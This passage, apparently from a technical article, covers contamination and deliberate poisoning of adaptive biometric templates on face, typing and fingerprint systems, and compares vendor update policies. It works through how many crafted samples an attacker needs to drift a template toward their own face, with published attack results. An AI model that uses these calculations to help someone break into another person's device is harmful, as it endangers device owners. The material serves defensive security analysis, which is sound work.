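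A vendor who wants to know the rate has to test enough siblings. Showing a rate below about one in a thousand takes 3,000 independent comparisons, which here means 3,000 different pairs of siblings. Thirty comparisons for each of 100 pairs are much weaker evidence, because they repeat the same 100 resemblances. An operator can reasonably ask whether the vendor's test included relatives.

A face matcher may fail to tell identical twins apart even before any update. If it accepts an enrolled person's twin in half of all attempts, the twin needs two attempts on average to get in, and storing the twin's samples makes an existing problem worse. Updating does more damage with someone like Ines, whom a fixed template would have kept out on almost every day of the year.

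Genes largely determine the shape of a face, but the fine details of fingerprints and irises also depend on chance events before birth, so these details differ even between identical twins. An operator who has to separate twins would do better to use fingerprints or irises than to set a stricter threshold for faces.

### When the tolerance grows along with the template

Some systems recalculate the update threshold from the template after each round of updates. If they base it on the differences among a person's own samples, one wrong sample makes that person's samples look more variable, which loosens the threshold.

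The crude matcher at the office door, which reduces each face to a single number, shows the effect. Mara enrolled with samples at 10 and 12, and her colleague Tom with 21 and 24. Suppose the door stores a new sample if its distance from the nearest stored one is no greater than the template's width, the distance between its two farthest samples. Mara's template starts with a width of 2. A visitor, Eva, then mistakenly uses Mara's badge for a few days.

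| Mara's template | Recalculated threshold | New sample | With recalculation | With the threshold fixed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12 | 2 | 14, from Eva | Stored | Stored |
| 10, 12, 14 | 4 | 17, from Eva | Stored | Discarded |
| 10, 12, 14, 17 | 7 | 21, from Tom | Stored | Discarded |

Both versions make the first mistake. The fixed threshold leads to no others, but recalculating it lets in Eva's next sample and then one from Tom, who had nothing to do with the original error. The recalculation rule here is deliberately extreme. A rule that used the average distance, or ignored the most distant few percent of comparisons, would widen the threshold more slowly.

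Recalculating the threshold can also have the opposite effect if the system derives it from comparisons between different people. In the previous section, the door used half the smallest gap between Mara's samples and Tom's. If a sample from Tom at 20 entered Mara's template, that gap would shrink to 1 and the threshold to 0.5, and hardly any new sample would qualify for either of them. In a system with one threshold for all users, a single wrong sample could stop updates for everyone. But this happens only when the impostor is also enrolled. Eva isn't, so comparing Mara's samples with Tom's doesn't reveal her.

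Orrù and colleagues recalculate the threshold after every batch, but they did not repeat their tests with a fixed threshold, so their results do not show how much the recalculation contributes to contamination. An operator can avoid this uncertainty by deriving the threshold only from supervised samples.

Even that may not be enough, because some matchers build a tolerance into the template itself. The 2013 typing experiment of Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, in *A New Protocol to Evaluate the Resistance of Template Update Systems*, used such a matcher. It records how long a person holds each key and how long the pauses between keys last. For each of these times, it accepts values in the range:

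lower × (0.95 − s/m) to upper × (1.05 + s/m)

Here m is the mean of the stored times, s is their standard deviation, and "lower" and "upper" are the smaller and larger of the mean and the median. The range widens as the stored times vary more.

Suppose a template stores ten hold times for one key, between 85 and 115 milliseconds, with a mean and median of 100 and a standard deviation of about 8. The matcher then accepts roughly 87 to 113 milliseconds. If two samples from an impostor who holds the key for 150 milliseconds replace two typical ones, the accepted range grows to about 77 to 137. After two more such replacements, it reaches just beyond 150, so the impostor's ordinary keystroke passes even though the match threshold has not changed.

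### What a strict threshold costs

The same experiment measured how many genuine samples an operator has to give up to keep impostors out. Its main dataset came from the researchers' earlier typing experiment, in which 51 people typed the password ".tie5Roanl" over eight sessions. The first session served as enrolment. The researchers built the template with the method that had ranked first in the earlier experiment, the average of a sliding and a growing sub-template.

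Giot and colleagues then varied the share of impostor samples among the attempts from 30% to 80%. Earlier tests had kept the total number of samples constant, so a user with 50 genuine samples per session kept only ten of them at an impostor share of 80%, and the system had few chances to correct itself. The new protocol keeps all 50 and adds impostor samples until the share is right:

impostor samples = genuine samples × share / (1 − share)

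At 80%, each session has 200 impostor samples. The genuine samples stay in chronological order because people's typing changes with practice. The impostor samples are inserted at random between them. The researchers ran each test 50 times and averaged the results.

The comparison used two update thresholds, both calculated from the enrolment session. The permissive one was the threshold at the equal error rate, and the strict one gave a false match rate of 1%. A second dataset, with 100 people and five sessions, served as a check.

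| | Permissive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 51 users: impostor samples stored | 11% on average | Under about 0.16% |
| 51 users: genuine samples missed | 16% on average, at most 26% | Over 84% |
| 100 users: impostor samples stored | 3% on average | Under about 0.03% |
| 100 users: genuine samples missed | 32% on average | Over about 91% |

The paper gives three different strict figures for the share of impostor samples stored with 51 users. In the text, the share is always below 0.1%. The chart's scale runs to 0.16%, so a few early values may have been slightly higher. The results table gives 6%. It also gives 55% for genuine samples missed, which contradicts the text's figure of at least 84%.

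The table's strict row looks like an average over both settings. The mean of 11% and almost zero is about 6%, and the mean of 16% and a little over 90% is about 55%. The missed updates in that row have a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, which would be odd if all the values were above 84% but fits a mixture of low and high ones. The row for the second dataset follows the same pattern. The text and the chart are therefore more reliable than the table here, and according to them the strict threshold let in about one impostor sample in a thousand. Giot and colleagues had set the threshold for a rate of 1% and do not explain why the result was so much lower.

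These percentages are shares of attempts, so the template's content also depends on how many genuine and impostor attempts there are. With equal numbers of each, the permissive averages would add about 13 impostor samples for every 100 genuine ones. With four impostor attempts for each genuine one, they would add 52, even if the matcher got no worse. A strict threshold that stores 0.1% of impostor samples and 10% of genuine ones would add one impostor sample per 100 genuine ones in the first case and four in the second.

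With the permissive threshold, the share of impostor samples that entered the template stayed below 10% and fell from session to session as long as impostors made up no more than half of the attempts. When they made up 60% or more, the share rose over the sessions, as one would expect if stored impostor samples helped later ones to enter. With the strict threshold, the proportion of impostor attempts made hardly any difference.

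Despite the contamination, the permissive setting had the lower EER. Giot and colleagues report that it recognised people better than the strict setting even when 80% of attempts came from impostors. They suggest that the many genuine updates cancelled out the wrong ones. The strict setting did only slightly better than no updating.

This is a weak argument for permissive updating in a real system. To calculate an EER, the tester resets the access threshold for each session knowing who typed what, which an operator doesn't know. The matcher's EER was also about 18%, poor by the standards of a modern face or iris system, so a threshold at that point was bound to admit many impostors.

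The choice of impostors matters even more for a household. The researchers drew them at random from the other users, all of whom typed naturally. At an impostor share of 30%, each of the 50 others supplied less than one sample per session on average. Their samples pull the template in many directions and may largely offset one another. Ines comes back every day, and her samples all pull the template toward the same face. The experiment probably understates how far one persistent relative can shift a template, though it didn't test this.

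A strict threshold does more harm when the trait changes quickly. The typing of someone still learning a password changes from one session to the next, and a system that misses over 84% of the samples can't keep up. An adult's face may need only one good sample every few months, and a daily user supplies more than that even if the system misses most of them. Giot and colleagues also pointed out in their earlier paper that the ideal rate of missed updates is not zero, because adding a very noisy genuine sample to the template does more harm than leaving it out. The strict setting is therefore the better default for faces on a shared device.

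### Better features store fewer strangers

A matcher that separates people more clearly can store more genuine samples without letting in more impostors. Tests of K-means, MDIST and other update rules on three face datasets, which Orrù also reports in her thesis, allow a comparison of BSIF, which computes texture patterns without a neural network, with embeddings from FaceNet, ResNet50 and SeNet50. The tests ran for five rounds of updates.

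She reports her results only as charts of the impostor share in the templates, without exact values. If the charts' scales show fractions, the top of each scale gives an approximate upper limit on that share for the worst of the seven update methods.

| Dataset | BSIF | FaceNet | ResNet50 | SeNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 people, controlled photographs over 1.5 years | 45% | 16% | 1.8% | 4.5% |
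| 187 people, partly controlled photographs | 30% | 16% | 4% | 5% |
| 16 people, photographs from the web | 40% | 9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

From BSIF to ResNet50, the limit fell by a factor of 7 to 29. FaceNet is also a neural network, but it improved on BSIF much less, so an operator can't assume that contamination is negligible just because a matcher uses embeddings. With six samples per template, even 4% contamination means about one wrong sample for every four people. On the daily photographs, the corresponding limit is 60% for all three networks.

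The web photographs probably make the networks look better than they are. They come from LFW, a collection of pictures of mostly well-known people, and all three networks were trained on celebrity photographs from MS-Celeb-1M, so some of the 16 people may well appear in both. The clearest evidence comes from the 59 people whom the University of Cagliari photographed itself.

This evidence doesn't show how well a network can tell relatives apart, because the people in these datasets are mostly strangers to one another. A network also learns to separate the people in its training data, where siblings are probably rare. A better network should help with Ines too, but perhaps by less than a factor of 7.

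### People who are easy to imitate

Kinship is only one reason a template may attract false matches. In NIST's 1998 evaluation of speaker recognition, George Doddington and colleagues found that errors were unevenly distributed among people, and they named the groups after animals, a classification known as Doddington's zoo. Most people are sheep, whom the matcher recognises easily. Goats are people it often rejects even when they are who they claim to be. Lambs are people whose templates others easily match, and wolves are people who easily match other people's templates.

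A user can be a lamb for several reasons. Their face may be close to the average of the enrolled population, so many people resemble it a little. The network may have been trained on few people of the user's age or ethnic group and so separate them badly. In the typing matcher, a user with an irregular rhythm has a wide range of acceptable times, so other people's typing is more likely to fall within it.

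An average FMR does not show such differences. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 990 have an FMR of one in 100,000 and ten are lambs with an FMR of one in 1,000. The average is about one in 50,000. If each template undergoes 365 independent impostor comparisons a year and the system stores every sample it accepts, after a year impostor samples would have contaminated the templates of about 3.6 of the 990 ordinary employees and 3.1 of the ten lambs, so one percent of the staff would account for nearly half of the contaminated templates.

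Operators can look for lambs in the impostor scores, but different measures can pick out different users. *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013) describes two approaches from earlier research. One compares a user's highest impostor score with the genuine score, and the other labels a user as a lamb if the average impostor score exceeds a set limit. Suppose Mara's impostor scores average 0.25 but reach 0.59 because of her sister, while Tom's average 0.40 and never exceed 0.48. Mara is the lamb by highest score, but Tom is by average. The highest score is the more useful warning for an updating system because a single false match is enough to start the drift. However, that score depends on who is in the comparison, and Ines has never enrolled.

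The effect of self-update differed strongly between the animal groups on Equinox, a face database, with an older matcher that compares networks of facial landmarks. This supports adjusting the update rule to the user. A lamb could have a stricter update threshold or no automatic updates, though the system would then miss more updates. For goats, the main problem is probably missed updates, because many of their genuine samples score too low to enter the template. A looser threshold would help them only if few other people score in the same range.

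A user can also move from one group to another while the system runs. Mara may have been a sheep at enrolment, but once her template includes one of her sister Ines's embeddings, she is a lamb, at least for Ines. An operator who looks for lambs only at enrolment will miss the users whom updates have made easy to imitate.

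## How an attacker can steer the template on purpose

Ines's face got into her sister's template by accident, because of poor light. An attacker can cause the same result deliberately through template poisoning, which means presenting a series of altered samples so that the update procedure gradually moves the template. Each sample is close enough to the current template for the system to accept and store it, but slightly closer to the attacker's own face than the one before. After enough updates, the system accepts the attacker's unaltered face.

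The first altered sample already gets the attacker in. Submitting more is useful to an attacker who wants to come back, because once the template has shifted to match their own face, they no longer need a mask or photograph that a guard might notice. Other attackers may only want to lock the owner out, and any template far enough from the owner's face does that.

### How far one sample moves the template

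Suppose the office door's one-number matcher now stores ten samples of Mara and compares each new sample with their average, which is 10. It accepts and stores every sample within a radius r of 4 around that average. Mara's colleague Paul normally produces samples around 22. To get in with those samples, he has to move the average to 18, a distance of 8, or 2r.

The door would reject a sample beyond 14, and one below 14 would move the average less, so Paul does best at exactly 14. If c is the average of n stored samples and x is the new sample, the new average is:

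c + (x − c)/(n + 1), if the system keeps all samples

c + (x − c)/n, if the store has a fixed size and the removal leaves the average in place

A sample on the boundary is a distance r from the average, so it moves the average by r/(n + 1) in the first case and by r/n in the second. With ten samples of Mara, the shift is 0.36 or 0.40. The boundary moves by the same amount, so Paul's next sample can be at 14.36 or 14.40.

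With a fixed size, every step has the same length, and i samples move the average by i × r/n. In a growing store the steps shrink, because each new sample is one among more:

total movement = r × (1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i))

| Distance to move the average | Samples needed, all kept | Samples needed, fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| r | 19 | 10 |
| 2r | 68 | 20 |
| 3r | 201 | 30 |

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses the same problem for a program that guards a web server. The program averages past requests, raises an alarm when a new one lies too far from the average, and keeps updating the average as requests arrive. An attacker who sends suitable requests can shift the average until a real attack counts as normal. For the fixed store, the paper gives the same result, i × r/n. For the growing store, it gives a simpler upper limit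 on the movement, r × ln(1 + i/n). By that limit, a movement of 2r takes at least 64 samples, slightly below the exact 68. The number of samples needed therefore rises exponentially with the distance in a growing store, but only in proportion to it in a fixed one.

If the door drops its oldest sample each time, as Mara's phone does, Paul needs even fewer samples, because the first ten to go are all Mara's and were slowing the average's movement. If those ten all lay at 10, he would need 13 samples instead of 20. Kloft and Laskov also simulated a rule that removes the stored sample most similar to the new one. The average still moved in proportion to the number of attack samples, though the rule might be expected to protect the template by preserving variety. With high-dimensional data, the average moved faster than under the plain fixed-size rule.

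With nearest-sample matching, Paul needs only two altered samples, at 14 and 18, because his ordinary sample at 22 is then within 4 of the stored sample at 18.

If the door still opened for samples within 4 of the average but stored only those within 2, Paul would need 40 samples with a fixed-size store and about 560 with a growing one. Having to supply 560 would probably deter him, but he might still attempt 40 if he could spread the work over several weeks while Mara is on leave.

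### When the owner keeps using the system

If Mara comes to work as usual, her own samples pull the average back. Each of Paul's samples pushes it r/n further out, and each of hers returns it by D/n, where D is the distance it has already moved. With ν as Paul's share of the incoming samples, the two effects balance when ν × r = (1 − ν) × D, so:

D = r × ν/(1 − ν)

Kloft and Laskov proved that the expected movement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the samples can move the average by only about 0.05r. To move it by 2r, Paul would have to supply two thirds of them.

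That guarantee assumes the system accepts all genuine samples. Once the average has moved by more than r, the door rejects Mara's typical samples and nothing pulls the template back, so a share somewhat above one half would probably be enough for Paul. The formula also averages over random orders of arrival, but Paul can choose when to submit his samples. If he has her phone overnight, his share is 100% until morning.

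The attacker may soon lose access. Suppose his face starts at a distance of 1.5r from the average, and he adds ten boundary samples to a growing store that already holds ten. The average moves 0.67r towards him, more than the 0.5r he needs. After seven more samples from the owner, the shift falls below 0.5r and the matcher rejects the attacker again, unless he has kept logging in and adding samples. With nearest-sample matching and a store that never deletes anything, the owner's later samples don't affect the attacker's access, and he can still get in a year later.

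### Early tests on faces, typing and fingerprints

In 2012, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues applied this analysis to faces in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*. They took 60 webcam photos of each of 40 people, in two sessions about two weeks apart. Their matcher used principal component analysis, an old method that describes each face by how it differs from an average face. Each template was the average of ten images.

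The researchers simulated each person attacking every other person, which gave 1,560 attacker-victim pairs. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker knows the victim's template, the matching method and both thresholds. They also assumed that the victim doesn't use the system during the attack. An attacker could present the altered faces as paper prints.

With a fixed-size store, five altered samples raised the attacker's chance of acceptance from about 1% to between 10% and 20%. After ten, it approached 50% for most victims. The system accepted victims almost as often as before after five samples, but markedly less often after ten, when it accepted the attacker more often than the victim. Replacing the template completely usually took 10 to 20 samples. A growing store slowed the attack considerably, although the attacker's chances still rose clearly within the first few samples.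 With five enrolled images instead of ten, the attack needed half as many samples, as the formulas predict.

The test also shows that a strict update threshold can offer little protection against a well-informed attacker. Biggio and colleagues used each person's zeroFAR threshold for updates and a looser one for access. The update threshold was so strict that most people's templates never took in a genuine sample. The altered samples still passed because the researchers had computed them to fall just inside that threshold.

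*Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to other matchers, to several templates per person and to attackers who, more realistically, know less. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes one attacker and victim in detail. The template was the average of the five latest accepted images, and the attacker had only a similar picture of the victim, such as one from a social network. This attacker needed more altered samples than one who knew the template, but both already had a high chance of getting in after submitting half of their samples.

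The victim in that example quickly lost access, which could give the attack away. Roli and colleagues regard this as a side effect that storing several templates per person would reduce. They also defend the worst-case assumption, because without it a system's safety could depend on keeping information secret from attackers.

Typing rhythm varies more from one sample to the next than a fingerprint or an iris, so a slow change is harder to tell from ordinary variation. In *Transforming animals in a cyber-behavioral biometric menagerie with Frog-Boiling attacks*, Wang, Serwadda and colleagues (2012) tested a gradual attack on several of the best typing matchers of the time, using a public dataset. The equal error rate, which would be 50% for random guessing, rose from 9.9–18.9% to 19.1–63.6%, depending on which template the attack steered the victims toward.

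These figures measure damage to the matcher as a whole, not the chance that a particular attacker gets in. Wang and colleagues describe the damage using the animal groups in Doddington's zoo, where whole groups of users went from being recognised well to being recognised badly. In a later dissertation, Wang (2020) describes altered samples that combine the slow change with random variation, so that the series looks less regular to the matcher.

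The published attack on fingerprint templates aims to lock the owner out. In *LOPA*, Xue, He and colleagues (2020) slightly shifted the ridge points recorded in a victim's template and submitted the results as new samples. The system stored them one after another until the real finger no longer matched. Average acceptance of the genuine fingers fell by 42.86%. The result doesn't show that an attacker could enter with their own finger, which would require moving the template to an entirely different arrangement of ridge points. The attacker also needs the victim's template data, which are harder to get than a photograph of a face.

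### The Oxford experiment

Biggio's matchers were already outdated when neural networks took over face recognition. Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues (2018), in *Fishy Faces*, were the first to poison a system built on such a network. They used FaceNet with a classifier trained on its embeddings, and added a single crafted image to the classifier's training data. Their most successful attacks caused an authentication error of more than 50%. But their attacker could write to the training data, which someone who can only show their face to a phone can't do.

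Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) designed an attack for that person in *Biometric Backdoors*. Their attacker has one picture of the victim that the system would accept, but he can't feed images into the phone electronically and doesn't know the stored template. In the main test, he also knows the neural network, the type of matcher and the update threshold. He wears coloured glasses frames that cover about 9% of the image on average and shift his embedding toward the victim's.

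Lovisotto and colleagues used photographs of 500 people from VGGFace2, a public collection. They set the thresholds on 100 of these people, at the equal error rate, and divided the other 400 into attackers and victims. They then drew 1,000 random attacker-victim pairs and attacked the same pairs on three networks, FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50. Each victim enrolled with ten images. The system kept every sample it accepted and used the same threshold for updates as for access. The researchers chose equal thresholds because they judged that products generally use them to keep up with changes in the user.

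An attack counted as successful if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's images without the glasses. The table gives the share of successful pairs after one, three and ten injections, including failed attempts.

| Network | New sample compared with | After 1 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | Average of the stored samples | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| FaceNet | Nearest stored sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |
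| VGG16 | Average of the stored samples | 4% | 19% | 85% |
| VGG16 | Nearest stored sample | 61% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | Average of the stored samples | 2% | 20% | 97% |
| ResNet-50 | Nearest stored sample | 38% | 95% | 96% |

Against a third matcher, which learns a boundary around the owner's samples, the attacker's success rate was between 81% and 94% after ten injections. Giving recent samples more weight helped the attacker. With FaceNet and averaging, it raised the success rate after three injections from 9% to 55%.

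The drift formula roughly explains the speed. FaceNet places its embeddings on a sphere of radius 1, where two unrelated faces typically lie about 1.4 apart. The threshold r in this test was 0.96, so most attackers started at about 1.5r and had to move the average by about 0.5r. In a growing store that starts with ten samples, seven boundary samples move the average that far. This is consistent with the low success rate after three injections and the high rate after ten.

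The thresholds made this easier. At the equal error rate, FaceNet with averaging accepted about one stranger in a hundred, far too many for a phone. If a stricter threshold reduced r to 0.7, the same attacker would start at 2r and need 19 boundary samples instead of seven. Lovisotto and colleagues did not test stricter settings, so their success rates may not carry over to a well-configured product.

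The attack worked much less often when the attacker didn't know the network. The researchers designed the glasses on one network and used them against another. For this test, they added a version of FaceNet trained on different photographs. Across the combinations of networks, the success rate after ten attempts ranged from 5% to 30% and averaged around 15%. The attack failed in 85% of pairs because the glasses never produced an acceptable sample, and in only 2% because ten injections were too few.

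Even these attackers were fairly well informed, because they had practised on the target system with other people's templates to estimate which altered samples would pass. An attacker could practise on a common phone by buying the same model, but could not buy a copy of a bank's server.

### Why the owner may notice nothing

The victims' own error rates barely changed in the Oxford experiment. With nearest-sample matching, those rates can't rise as long as the threshold stays fixed and the system deletes nothing. Adding a sample can only reduce the distance between the owner's face and the nearest stored sample, or leave it unchanged. The altered samples therefore extend the accepted region toward the attacker without removing any part that belongs to the owner.

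An averaged template can match two people only if it lies within r of both, so they can be at most 2r apart. At the office door, Mara and Paul are 3r apart, so by the time the average has moved close enough to match Paul, it no longer matches Mara. With FaceNet at the test's loose threshold, two typical strangers are only about 1.5r apart. After ten injections into a store of ten, the average lies roughly halfway between them, so the matcher accepts both.

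In Biggio's earlier work, victims of similar attacks lost access. Lovisotto and colleagues cite rejection rates from that work of over 40% after five altered samples and over 90% after ten. They attribute the difference from their own results mainly to the size and type of the store. Biggio's templates held five images and discarded old ones, so five altered samples could replace all of the owner's images. A growing store that starts with ten enrolment images still holds all of them after ten altered samples are added.

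Other people's chances of getting in hardly changed either, because the accepted region grew toward one face in a space of hundreds of dimensions, where most other faces lie in other directions. Only the matcher that learns a boundary around the owner's samples accepted slightly more strangers as the attack went on. An operator who watches overall error rates would therefore probably miss the attack, and the victim would have no reason to complain.

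### How practical the attack is

Lovisotto and colleagues ran the attack entirely on stored photographs, using software to draw glasses frames onto the faces. They didn't test printed glasses in front of a camera, but they chose colours that a printer can reproduce and designed each pair of frames to work across several photographs of the attacker. The published procedure used the same photographs to design and test the frames, which probably made the results look better than they would be with new images. The researchers suggest setting some photographs aside for testing. They also point out that poisoning requires finer control than ordinary impersonation, because each sample has to land at a particular distance from the template.

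An attacker would also need new frames for each step and repeated access to the victim's device. A stranger could hardly manage this. A flatmate or colleague could, but may already know the passcode if the phone is shared.

A limit on failed attempts is more likely to stop an attacker who doesn't know the matcher's network than one who does. Lovisotto and colleagues report that Apple's Face ID asks for the PIN after five failures. In their tests with a known network, the system accepted at least 79% of the samples the attacker expected to pass. If failures were independent, the chance of five in a row would be about one in 2,400, so the limit would rarely matter. But some pairs are harder than others, so failures cluster. Against an unknown network, most attackers never get a sample accepted, so the limit would end many attacks on the first day.

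Liveness checks, which test whether a real face is in front of the camera, are better at stopping printed photographs than a living person in unusual glasses. Many phones still lack an effective check. The consumer organisation Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022, and a printed photograph unlocked 133 of them, according to Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don't detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers*. A thief with a photograph of the owner doesn't need to poison the template on such a phone, as Lovisotto and colleagues also argue. Poisoning is most useful against systems that reject photographs but accept altered real faces. A phone that measures depth or infrared light might not respond to coloured frames, and the Oxford experiment did not include such a phone.

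The three networks date from the mid-2010s. A newer network that separates people better would put more distance, measured in r, between attacker and victim, making the attack longer. But accuracy on ordinary faces doesn't guarantee resistance to altered ones. In the Oxford tests on networks unknown to the attacker, a network's ordinary error rate was only weakly related to how often attacks on it succeeded. There seems to be no published replication with a current network or on a real phone, so the success rate against today's products is unknown.

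More recent research has weakened one assumption behind users' protection, that an attacker can't find out what the template contains. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) recovered templates using only a system's yes and no answers. Face images generated from those templates passed the system more than 98% of the time. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) reduces the number of queries such a reconstruction takes. An attacker who knew the template would no longer have to guess where the boundary lies.

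Rahimi's attack requires injecting many samples electronically, and an attacker who can do that can already log in with the reconstructed face. Poisoning the template would only let the attacker back in after the operator has blocked electronic injection. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* also assumes that the attacker has the system's exact network and leaves attacks with a substitute network to future work.

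An attacker who has access to enrolment can get in faster that way than through template updates. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack that puts one poisoned sample into the database during enrolment, after which anyone wearing a certain accessory can pass. Its tests covered six face recognition models, five commercial services and three connected devices. Switching off automatic updates would not prevent this attack, because it doesn't rely on changing the template gradually. An operator would have to control who enrols and what they wear when they enrol.

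## Confirming the user's identity before a sample is stored

With self-update, storing one wrong sample makes storing another more likely, whether the first got there by accident or through poisoning. A confirmed update prevents this feedback by requiring a condition that does not depend on the match score. For example, if a phone stores a sample only after somebody enters the passcode, a stranger whose face is already in the template can't guess the passcode any more easily.

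A system can also store samples that the matcher rejects if evidence from outside the matcher confirms the user's identity. After Mara's cycling accident, a guard at the office door could have checked her identity card and had the system store an image of her swollen face on the first morning.

### How much each kind of evidence proves

Suppose a phone has just rejected a face that nearly matched, and somebody then enters the correct passcode. Bayes' rule shows how much this changes the odds that the face was Mara's:

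odds after = odds before × P(passcode | Mara) / P(passcode | other person)

Suppose a sample is equally likely to have come from Mara or a stranger before anyone enters the passcode. Mara enters her four-digit code correctly nine times in ten, and a stranger guesses it once in 10,000 tries, so a correct entry raises the odds to 9,000 to 1 in Mara's favour. If the other person is instead her sister Ines, who knows the code, a correct entry leaves the odds even because Ines also enters it correctly nine times in ten.

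| Evidence | What it shows | Against a stranger | Against a relative at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official who checks a document | The person at the camera resembles the photograph | Strong | Fairly strong, weaker for twins |
| Security key, a small device that proves its presence cryptographically | Somebody has the key | Strong unless stolen | Weak if the key lies in the hall |
| Passcode | Somebody knows it | Strong unless observed | Weak if the family shares it |
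| Second biometric trait | Another part of the body matches | Depends on that matcher's FMR | Strong for a fingerprint or iris, weaker for a voice |
| Usual place, time or network | The device is being used as usual | Weak | Almost none |

Confirmation by an official comes first because the official can also see who is in front of the camera. With a passcode, one person can enter the code while another presents their face.

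Android's *Biometrics* places PINs, patterns and passwords in the top tier of authentication and biometrics in the second. That ranking makes sense for keeping thieves out of a phone. For deciding whose face to store in a shared household, a fingerprint is better evidence than a passcode, because a user can tell her sister a passcode but not a fingerprint. Context, such as location, is most useful for blocking updates. A phone could refuse to store new faces in an unfamiliar city, but being at home does not show which sister is holding it.

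### What Apple, Google and Microsoft do

Research papers often describe how these products worked years ago, so the table is based on the makers' current documentation: Apple's *Facial matching security* for Face ID, Apple's *Biometric security* for its fingerprint and iris systems, Google's *Unlock your Pixel device with your face*, and Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips*.

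| System | After an ordinary match | After a near miss and the correct passcode | How long the new data stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Face ID | May keep the sample if its quality is sufficient | Takes another capture and adds it | A finite number of matches, not disclosed |
| Apple Touch ID (fingerprint) | Extends the stored map of the finger | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Apple Optic ID (iris, on the Vision Pro headset) | Updates the template each time | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
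| Google Pixel Face Unlock | Updates the face model with images from use; which ones is not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Windows Hello face | No automatic update described | No automatic update described; the user can start a scan that adds a template | Apparently until the user removes it |

Face ID's ordinary update is a self-update that expires. Face ID can also learn from a failed match, but only if the match scored above a certain threshold and the user enters the passcode immediately afterward. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives shaving off a full beard as an example of a change that needs the passcode. Face ID discards a sample added after a failed match once the user stops matching against it, after a finite number of matches, or when the user resets Face ID. Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* (2025) also describes both kinds of update.

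Apple does not give the near-miss threshold or the number of matches. It also does not say whether the extra capture must resemble the template, or whether an ordinary match must pass a stricter threshold before Face ID keeps the sample. Lovisotto and colleagues judged that products generally use the same threshold for access and updates. Apple mentions only the quality of the new sample, which is consistent with that view but does not confirm it. Apple puts the chance that a random person can unlock a phone at less than one in a million with a single enrolled appearance, but does not say whether that figure includes the effect of updates.

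The ordinary update seems to have changed little since Apple's *FaceID Security Guide*, which described it in nearly the same words. The wording of the expiry rule for passcode-confirmed samples has changed. A report in the AI Incident Database quotes Apple as writing that Face ID discards them "after a finite number of unlocks and if you stop matching against it", while the current text has "or" instead of "and". A sample that somebody kept matching might have stayed indefinitely under the older wording, but the current rule has it discarded eventually. Apple may only have corrected an ambiguous sentence.

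Touch ID adds overlapping parts of the fingerprint to its stored map as the owner uses it. Apple requires the passcode to enroll or remove a finger, but mentions no such check for extending an existing finger's map. Optic ID updates its template to cope with changes in lighting and pupil size.

Google's Pixel 4 "occasionally" used unlock images to improve the face model, according to Pocket-lint. For current Pixels, Google suggests that people whose appearance has changed significantly delete the model and enrol again, so the automatic update is probably meant for smaller changes.

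Other manufacturers' Android phones may work differently. Android's Compatibility Definition Document, which sets the conditions a device must meet, requires the user to confirm or create a PIN, pattern or password before adding a new biometric. The rule does not mention samples that the phone adds to an existing template, so a company choosing phones for its staff would have to ask the manufacturer how its phones handle them.

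On Windows, the user selects "Improve recognition" and scans their face again, for instance after getting glasses. Windows asks for the PIN first, according to the how-to site Geek Rewind. This is closer to a small re-enrolment than to an automatic update, with the advantage that nobody does it by accident. The extra template still gives an impostor another chance to match. Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication*, written for Windows 10, describes a threshold that rises when several people enrol on one device, but not whether it rises when one person adds templates.

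Fingerprints on Windows are harder to assess. Microsoft describes sensors that match fingerprints and store the templates on their own chip, so whether a template changes with use may depend on the sensor's manufacturer.

### When a relative knows the passcode

In November 2017, soon after the iPhone X went on sale as the first phone with Face ID, *Wired* reported that a ten-year-old boy could unlock his mother's. The phone rejected him after she enrolled her face again. When she repeated the enrolment in dim indoor light, he unlocked it after a few tries and then repeatedly. Apple pointed to its existing warning about siblings, twins and children under 13. In a video from the same month, a man unlocked his brother's iPhone X, and the brothers reportedly explained later that he had typed the passcode after earlier failed attempts.

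These cases are anecdotes, and nobody outside Apple could inspect the templates. Poor light at enrolment, rather than an update, might explain the boy's first success, though his later successes would fit a self-update. The brothers' account matches the passcode route Apple describes.

A calculation with the household phone shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the phone stores nothing after an ordinary match, but adds a sample whenever a face scores between 0.50 and 0.60 and the correct passcode follows. This seems cautious, but Ines's ordinary score of 0.55 is in the middle of that range. With the same random variation as before, and assuming that she types the passcode after every rejection:

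| Ines's embeddings in the template | Chance that her face unlocks the phone | Chance that the phone stores a new sample of her | Average attempts until it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 1 |
| 1 | 11% | 89% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.7% | About 150 |

Under self-update, it took a one-in-a-thousand accident for her first sample to be stored. Here it takes one evening. After about six attempts, the template holds three of her embeddings, and updating nearly stops because she rarely needs the passcode. Mara still gets in as easily as before.

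Mara can't replace her sister's samples in the template either, because she almost never has a near miss and so the phone almost never stores a sample of her. If the phone also stored ordinary matches and Mara used it 50 times a day, Ines's samples would be gone within hours. In this household, contamination lasts longer on the phone that requires a passcode before storing a sample.

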